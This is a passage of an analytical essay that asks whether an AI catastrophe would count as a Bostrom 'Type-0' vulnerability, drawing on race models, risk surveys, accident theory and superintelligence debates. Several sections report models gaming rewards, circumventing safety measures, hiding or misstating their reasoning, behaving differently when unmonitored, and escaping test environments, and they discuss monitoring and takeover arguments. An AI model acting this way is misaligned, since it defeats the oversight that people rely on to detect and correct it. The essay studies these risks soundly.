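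For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of the 24 risk types used by Allmendinger and colleagues would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years. Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, they put the chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 types, with dangerous AI capabilities highest at 21.5 per cent. With practical safeguards, the estimates stayed above 10 per cent for five types and above 5 per cent for all 24.

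These numbers are very high, but "catastrophic" here means something much smaller than civilizational devastation. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants gave AI roughly a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century.

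The 24 estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap heavily, so the combined figure should be lower. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The dangerous-capabilities category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so the 21.5 per cent figure is not an estimate of accident risk. Saeri and colleagues present the results as a summary of expert belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

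People inside the laboratories have become more outspoken. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, who still led the company's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

In November, the Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could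 slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources were anonymous, and employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than those who don't. But the sources went further than the 2023 statement by describing mechanisms. Developers reward models for passing tests, and the sources said that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning models write before acting, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version. These claims are about existing systems, and people inside the companies could check them.

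A warning can be wrong, as Edward Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere was, but it does show that the hazard is not hidden in the sense of "unsuspected". It may not rule out a Type-0 catastrophe, since people who suspect one danger may encounter a different one.

### Looking for problems nobody has found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with known and unknown misalignment separately. The company argues that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished ones. It acknowledges that it could be wrong if models have stronger covert abilities or recognize tests more often than it believes,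 or if their behavior changes suddenly as they get larger.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

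They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is damaging because a report of low risk is weak evidence if the methods often miss high risk. As an invented example, suppose we start with a 10 per cent suspicion that the risk is high, and that the methods report low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If they miss a high risk only 5 per cent of the time, a report of low risk cuts our suspicion to about 0.6 per cent. If they miss it 60 per cent of the time, the same report cuts our suspicion only to about 6.6 per cent.

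Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and Mills's sources said that both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

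METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

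## Would a catastrophe from advanced AI be Type-0?

As far as Bostrom gives an answer, it is no. In a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he suggests that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. Competition might force the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks, so each developer would have a reason to risk a disaster that none of them wants.

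The note covers only one way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A loss of control over a highly capable system would be Type-0 if the risk was hidden, devastation was the default outcome, and the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. A catastrophe caused by a race clearly fails the last condition, but AI could also cause a catastrophe without a race.

### How a race creates risk

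Bostrom's note cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

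A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The variable e is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning.

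Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop reducing their safety when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

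For example, with two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
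|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities all make a disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it will probably lose the race if it is careful, and the danger of its own AI only matters if it wins. When all capabilities are public, the leader also knows how close the second-place team is, and takes far fewer precautions if the gap is small. Teams that don't know where they stand can't adjust their risks in this way.

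The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions. With μ = 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information would choose complete safety. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own skill, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to have low skill.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and favoring lines of research that offer little reward for taking risks. Secrecy about capabilities could also help, but it could make trust harder to build.

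The model's assumptions make these disasters Type-2a. The teams know how much risk they are taking, and a team can always make its system completely safe by working more slowly, so a project with no rivals would choose complete safety. Real developers don't know the exact risk, and they may not be able to make a system completely safe however slowly they work. The model shows how a race could cause a disaster that nobody wants, but it doesn't show how much of the real danger comes from racing.

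### How much of the danger comes from racing?

Many American politicians and executives already describe AI development as a race with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. They think an AI race, like earlier arms races, could lead to defeat by a rival or to war, and that it could also lead to humans losing control of AI.

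Rendall and colleagues also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. This doesn't rule out a Type-2a disaster, since a country may race if it wrongly believes its rival is racing. The Manhattan Project's leaders similarly feared that Germany's bomb program was more advanced than it was.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows how a rival could make a known risk harder to reduce. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the risk of losing control of AI below about 1 per cent a month. Without further safety research, the risk from the most advanced model would be about 57 times that limit. Reducing the risk to the limit would take about 17 months, even if the developer put all its computing power into safety research.

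The developer has at most 30 months, because full-speed development takes 18 and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could not both keep the risk below the limit and stay ahead. Without a rival, it could take more time. A catastrophe caused by the developer running out of time would therefore be a coordination failure, even though nobody had known how productive the research would be.

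Self-interest may also lead countries to stop racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's best response to its rival depends on the gap between their capabilities and on the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain level of risk, the country's rational choice is to pause. The paper uses 15 per cent as its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

This result seems to conflict with the 80 per cent risk that five teams accept in the racing model, but the difference depends on how bad losing is. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it has little reason to hold back. A country that would much rather lose the race than lose control of AI will stop at a lower risk, provided it recognizes the risk. Such a country is most likely to race into disaster if it underestimates the danger, so ignorance can also contribute to a Type-2a catastrophe.

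### Was the risk hidden, and was devastation the default?

The heads of the leading AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause extinction. In a worked example, Gan uses a starting estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75 per cent over a year and a half of full-speed development. This estimate is a judgment, not a measured rate, but a risk that people describe in these terms is not hidden in the sense of "unsuspected".

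A particular flaw could still be hidden. Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between "state" risk and "step" risk. State risk comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it accumulates for as long as people use the model. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A hidden flaw could cause harm in either case, but step risk is closer to Bostrom's idea of an unpleasant surprise on discovery. Slowing down reduces step risk only if people use the extra time to learn how to make the next model safer.

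It is even less clear that devastation would be the default. If the 75 per cent estimate is right, developing AI at full speed would likely lead to a loss of control. But in the same scenario, a developer that did enough safety research first could reduce the chance to 8 per cent, even if the research was much less productive than expected. Doing so would cost customers about 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. On these figures, the default depends on how people develop the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, would attribute the danger to the technology itself.

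Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that human extinction is far from certain even if someone deploys a misaligned superintelligence. But his definition of civilizational devastation doesn't require extinction, so a permanent loss of human control could meet it even if most people survived.

### The best case for Type-0

The case for calling an AI catastrophe Type-0 is strongest when developers are not racing each other. Suppose the United States and China merge their AI projects, agree on a way to verify that nobody is working in secret, and spend five years testing a single system. The testers look for every danger that experts have proposed and find nothing serious. Independent reviewers agree that the remaining risk is negligible, and both governments approve the system for general use. It then causes a catastrophe because of a flaw that nobody suspected, and later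 versions built the same way would have shared it.

This would meet the conditions for Type-0. The people involved mean well, give the technology at least ordinary scrutiny, and proceed even though they are coordinated. Devastation is also the default outcome, because the flaw is in the technology itself rather than in one badly built copy.

The risk could still count as hidden even though people had been warning about AI for decades, because general warnings don't identify the specific fact that was missed. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that hydrogen bombs were dangerous, but they didn't expect lithium-7 to add so much to the explosion. It seems fair to call the remaining flaw hidden if the reviewers had good reasons to think they had dealt with the known dangers, but much less fair if they had left one unresolved and hoped for the best.

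Surprises of this kind are plausible. Researchers discovered by accident that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This did no great harm because it happened in an experiment. A similar surprise in a much more capable system could be discovered too late to correct.

Passing safety tests may also be weak evidence that a system is safe. In one of Bostrom's 2026 models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass any one test four times out of five. Such tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Real tests could be more or less informative.

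An investigator trying to distinguish a Type-0 catastrophe from one caused by a race would need evidence about why the developers stopped testing. Internal records might show that managers refused a staff request for six more months of testing because a competitor was about to release its own system, or that the company weakened its safety rules after a rival moved ahead. Either would point to Type-2a. If the developer had a comfortable lead and had finished every test its staff wanted, competition would be a poor explanation.

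How the flaw was found would also matter. If another team found it within weeks using existing methods, the developers had probably stopped looking too soon. More time might not have helped if finding it took a new theory. Developers in a hurry can miss a flaw, so investigators would have to ask not only whether they knew about it, but also what a less hurried group would have learned.

They would also need evidence of how developers behave without competitive pressure. If developers regularly paused once their rivals agreed to pause, this would suggest that competition had been driving them, whereas continuing despite a reliable agreement would suggest that they thought the benefits worth the risk. A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to investigate it, so the most useful evidence would have to come from earlier decisions and smaller failures.

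The evidence so far points more toward a race. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead was a few months, which leaves little time for anyone to stop voluntarily. Developers also know that losing control is a serious possibility. If a catastrophe happened under these conditions, the immediate cause might be an unsuspected flaw, but the catastrophe would probably fit Type-2a better. The case for Type-0 would be stronger if developers agreed to slow down and still missed the flaw.

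### A gamble that everyone accepts

Well-coordinated people might also know about a large risk and decide to take it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

His basic timing model keeps the assumptions of his simpler model, which compares launching now with never launching. It counts only the life expectancy of people alive now and assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. A single decision-maker chooses the launch date, and safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year.

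Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch once the risk of killing everyone is no higher than:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 per cent. Under the model, people should therefore launch when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five. The starting risk affects how long they wait but not how much risk they accept at launch, unless it is already below the limit.

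| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Highest acceptable risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the model, the acceptable risk is highest when research is slowest, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. The wait in this table is longest when research moves at a moderate speed. Fast research makes the launch safe enough within a few years.

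Bostrom also varies the assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait before launch, at a 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Old, ill or poor people would generally benefit from an earlier launch than young, comfortable people would, because they have less to lose by taking the risk or less time to wait.

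In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists and researchers can study it directly. In this version, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, partly because a badly designed pause could push development toward less careful countries or companies.

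Other models also find that a substantial risk could be acceptable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the model, people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, possibly because selfish developers might respond by launching sooner.

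Critics objected mainly to what Bostrom's arithmetic left out. In an online discussion of the paper with Bostrom, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people care about more than their own years of life, and may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing a view that counts only existing people, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

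In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that the paper ignores consent. He thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He also expects most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess without survey data behind it, but it shows how far people's preferences might differ from those assumed in the model. In the online discussion, Bostrom compared his analysis to advice for a surgical patient, who still makes the final decision.

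A catastrophe from advanced AI would be neither Type-0 nor Type-2a if people had coordinated properly and knowingly accepted the risk.

Haggstrom's objection matters to this classification as well as to ethics. If a few companies accept a 19 per cent risk that most of humanity would refuse, they may be coordinated with each other but not with everyone else who could die. In his strangelet example, Bostrom treats a similar gap between science funders' priorities and the public's as a possible coordination problem. By the same reasoning, the companies' gamble would be closer to Type-2a, because they would be imposing a known risk on people who had not agreed to it.

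### Whose ignorance and whose intent?

In the strangelet scenario, only people can know or intend anything. AI complicates this, because a system might act in ways its developers forbid, despite having information that they forbid it. A Type-0 vulnerability doesn't require ill-intentioned actors, but Bostrom doesn't say whether the technology itself could count as such an actor.

A 2025 safety paper from Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A harmful action counts as misalignment if the AI system knows that it goes against the developer's intent, and as a mistake if the system doesn't know this. For example, an AI system running a chemical plant might open a valve and cause a blocked pipe to burst. If it had no information that the pipe was blocked, it made a mistake. If it had that information and knew that the operators didn't want the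 valve opened, but opened it to meet a production target, it was misaligned.

The developer intends neither outcome, so both cases fit the usual definition of an AI accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a risk by several separate features instead of a single label, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from people or an AI system, and whether the system is competent. An incompetent system fails at something people want, as when a plant bursts a pipe by mistake. A competent system can succeed at something people don't want, as when a plant exceeds its target by breaking a rule.

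A strangelet would differ from both. It would convert ordinary matter because of the forces between particles, without any information about what physicists wanted. It couldn't make a mistake or disobey, because it would have no task or instructions.

Some people will object that saying an AI system "knows" anything is imprecise. A language model calculates outputs from inputs, and it may produce "the developers would not want this" because similar sentences appeared in its training data. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that led to its action. If this objection is right, the line between misalignment and mistakes could depend more on how we describe the system than on how it works.

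This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems have beliefs or motives like ours, but we can make the distinction without settling what knowledge is. Researchers can check whether a system has information about its developer's wishes, whether that information affects its actions, and whether it behaves differently when it seems that nobody is watching. Unlike a strangelet, which would behave the same way with or without a detector present, a system that breaks a rule only when it appears to be unmonitored is using information about its monitors.

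Some cases will still be unclear, such as the Anthropic models that gained access to real computer systems in 2026. A model that believed it was in a simulation, as the company had told it, would have been mistaken about the effects of its actions. But if a model dismissed evidence that it was affecting real computers, its behavior would fall somewhere between a mistake and misalignment.

Type-0 seems to depend on the human actors' intentions. Bostrom is describing people who decide to use a technology, and the coordination condition concerns what those people would have decided. A misaligned system could therefore cause a Type-0 catastrophe even if it knowingly acted against their wishes. If we counted the system as an ill-intentioned actor, the case would look more like Type-1. The fit would be poor, though, because Type-1 is about technology so easy to use that some of the many people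 who have it will cause devastation, while a misaligned system might do so by itself.

The system's knowledge still affects whether people can discover the danger. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. Repeated physics experiments don't have this problem because particles can't recognize a test. If an AI system recognizes every test and behaves well for that reason, a hundred successful tests may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

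## Is the danger in the technology itself?

An AI system that hid its misalignment from every test would be dangerous however careful its developers were. Many people would call such a technology inherently destructive, but that phrase can mean three things:

- **Capacity:** the technology can release great harm.
- **Default:** great harm is what normally follows from its discovery.
- **Incurability:** no design or rule could make it safe.

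A technology is a Type-0 vulnerability only if it causes harm by default, and the capacity to cause harm doesn't guarantee that. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization, and civilization survived. But this doesn't show whether survival was the default outcome. One estimate that Bostrom cites gives the two countries less than a 50 per cent chance of having avoided nuclear war, in which case we were lucky. Other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, thought the chance of nuclear war had always been very low.

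A technology can also cause harm by default even when the harm is easy to prevent. If physicists learned that collisions at a certain energy produced dangerous strangelets, they could prevent a disaster by never running their accelerators at that energy. The disaster would happen only because nobody knew about the danger.

Incurability is harder to define because it depends on what "safe" means. No design or rule reduces the risk of driving to zero, but nobody expects cars to end civilization. The claim that a danger is incurable matters when the remaining risk is too high to accept. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent the damage. If no protection is possible and technology doesn't regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

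### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the two properties that Perrow thought made a system prone to such accidents.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect each other in ways people don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads quickly and automatically, leaving little time to step in. An assembly line is tightly coupled, because one stopped machine halts everything, but it isn't complex in Perrow's sense, because its parts act in a simple sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of the sociology department wouldn't immediately hurt the physics department. Nuclear power plants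 and large aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have warned the operators. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light gave a false reading. Each fault was ordinary, but together they confused the operators long enough for part of the reactor's core to melt.

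Any one combination like this is extremely unlikely, but a complex plant has an enormous number of them. A system with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs. Suppose that a billion independent combinations could each cause a disaster, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 per cent. Looking for warning signs wouldn't help much, because a stuck valve looks the same on the day it contributes to a disaster as it does on all the days when it causes no harm.

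Perrow thought that only a minority of accidents were like this, and he excluded the *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters. But according to an article on the website Cost of Living, he concluded that people should abandon technologies such as nuclear power, where an accident can be catastrophic. That conclusion relies on capacity and incurability. It doesn't require harm by default, at least on the scale of a civilization, because reactors can run for decades without a serious accident and even a bad one leaves most of the world unharmed.

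### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore off at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out of the cabin and died. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived.

Boeing's engineers had planned for tears in the fuselage. They divided its metal skin into panels about 10 inches square and put straps around each panel to redirect a spreading crack. A tear was supposed to open a flap at a single panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. The engineers knew that some early 737s developed small cracks, but laboratory work and decades of experience suggested that inspectors would find these long before they became dangerous.

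On this plane, salt water had crept between poorly bonded sheets of aluminum, and tiny cracks had formed along a line of rivets. The cracks suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps couldn't stop it. Nobody had tested the metal under that combination of bad bonding, rivet layout and sea air, so the regulators' safety tests couldn't reveal the mistake.

Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that results from a well-founded but false belief. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) argues that such accidents are unavoidable because an unlimited number of conditions might matter to a test and testers can control only some of them. They have to choose which ones using theories that might be wrong.

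Investigators put more of the blame on the airline. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, they found that the probable cause was the maintenance program's failure to detect the bonding and fatigue damage. Both explanations can be right. Better inspections might have saved this plane, and the false belief about cracks explains why engineers expected the straps to work if the inspections failed. But the official finding makes Flight 243 a weaker example of an unavoidable accident.

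| | Normal accident (Perrow) | Epistemic accident (Downer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unlikely combination of ordinary faults | A well-founded belief that is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Would the same accident happen again? | Almost certainly not | Yes, until someone corrects the belief |
| What engineers learn | Very little about the parts that failed | Where their theories and tests were wrong |

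Perrow and Downer both think some accidents are inevitable, but only Downer's resemble Type-0. The designers of Castle Bravo had a false belief about lithium-7, and any other team that shared it and built the same bomb would have been surprised too. A false belief can therefore make disaster the default outcome. Perrow's accidents come from chance combinations, such as stuck valves and covered lights, that might not recur at the same plant in ten thousand years. Engineers also already know that valves stick, so these accidents don't depend on a single unknown fact.

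One of Downer's examples comes closer to Type-0 than the airliner does. In the late 1990s a German company altered a common bacterium so that it turned plant waste into alcohol and left a sludge that farmers could use as fertilizer. Researchers in Oregon added the sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil where wheat was growing, and the wheat died within two weeks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's initial tests had used sterile soil, which lacked the microorganisms the bacterium had to interact with to do this damage.

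The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, later warned that field trials could have spread the bacterium worldwide and ruined crops. She withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved the trials and accepted that these fears went beyond what the team had observed. The experiment is good evidence that official tests had missed a hazard, but much weaker evidence that devastation was the default. The bacterium killed wheat in soil samples, which doesn't show that it would have spread around the world.

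People can learn from epistemic accidents, which is their great advantage over normal ones. Downer thinks airliners became so safe because investigators studied the accidents over tens of millions of flights and manufacturers kept building similar planes, so the lessons still applied. But people can only learn this way if they survive their mistakes, and they might not survive one with a Type-0 technology.

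### The argument that superintelligence kills by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, make a similar point about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands in detail what the numbers do.
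2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. It keeps working toward a result when something gets in the way.
3. The results it works toward may have little to do with what its developers wanted. Evolution favored humans who passed on their genes, but humans invented contraception and sugar-free sweeteners.
4. Few of the aims that could emerge this way are best served by keeping people alive and free. People use resources, and they might build a rival system.
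5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, probably by means that people can't predict.
6. Developers can practice only on systems too weak to win such a conflict. Their methods then have to work the first time on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding, and they don't say that nobody could ever build one safely. If they are right, a system built this way would be a black ball. It would also be Type-0 only if the hazard were hidden, and they have warned about it in a widely read book.

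Emergent misalignment is some evidence for the third step, because it shows that training can produce behavior that developers didn't want or predict. But the affected models misbehave in only some of their answers, which falls far short of showing that a superintelligence's aims would leave no room for people. The fourth step has to supply that connection, and experiments on present models can do little to test it.

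### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that a capable system must also become powerful, meaning able to change the world to fit its goals. People decide what a system can access and do, and they can monitor it and install automatic shut-offs.

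Narayanan and Kapoor think any system would have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. A deceptive system might pass such tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

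Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have good reasons to prevent ordinary accidents, and regulation to help where those reasons are too weak. Their evidence includes self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, moved ahead of its competitors. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This evidence covers only a few companies, and it is easier to blame a car for a crash than to trace the harm done by something like a social media feed. They also give social media as a case where the market did not provide enough safety.

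In a good reply to the paperclip example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the robot gets caught because it isn't clever enough to wait. A more capable system could behave well until people could no longer stop it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a system can't give itself legal authority over a power station by rewriting its code. But it might persuade, deceive or hack the people who have that authority, so whether the danger is in the technology itself depends partly on how well those limits would constrain a very capable system.

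The incidents of 2026, in which AI models got out of their test environments, provide some evidence for each side. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but these models reached real computers while their developers were still testing them. On the other hand, Anthropic's models got online because of a misconfigured network, the kind of mistake that ordinary security practices can prevent.

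Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled it. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Every Type-0 hazard would look speculative in advance, because each depends on a fact not yet known, such as whether nitrogen can burn in a nuclear explosion. It also matters whether researchers will have the answer before someone builds the system.

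*AI is not normal technology* objects more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its effects could be gradual at first and sudden later. Narayanan and Kapoor do limit their forecast, and say they don't know what would follow the world they describe.

### Power without loss of control

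In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the main danger of a superintelligence is the power it would confer, whoever held it, and that the debate pays too much attention to whether the system escapes human control. A system that understood nature very deeply would make useful discoveries, but it would also be likely to find any "recipes for ruin" that exist, meaning cheap and simple ways to kill most of humanity. Quantum mechanics helped produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and Nielsen doubts that people could have had the benefits without the dangers.

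Aligning one system wouldn't solve this problem. A company's model might refuse to design a virus for a doomsday cult, but an army or another developer could build a model that would comply. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

Small changes in difficulty can matter a great deal. Bostrom thinks civilization might well survive in a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

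Something this destructive could be possible even if it has never occurred in nature. Cosmic rays have already caused many of the collisions that physicists worried about, which offers some reassurance about those collisions, but in earlier notes Nielsen explains why this kind of argument can fail. Water molecules, for example, have so many possible arrangements that billions of years of chance have produced almost none of them. Someone who understood water well could search directly for a dangerous arrangement, and a superintelligence might understand many other things well enough to do the same.

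Most of Nielsen's examples are closer to Type-1 than to Type-0, because somebody has to want to use the recipe. But people might also find such a recipe by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed mice naturally resistant to the disease and about half of the vaccinated ones. More recently, scientists were working toward "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones. Many of them stopped after concluding that immune systems might not recognize such bacteria. If they had made and released mirror bacteria before realizing this, and the bacteria had spread as they feared, the result would have been very close to Type-0.

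These examples also complicate the idea that danger is in a technology itself. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters, so an organism that is harmless in one world could be devastating in another.

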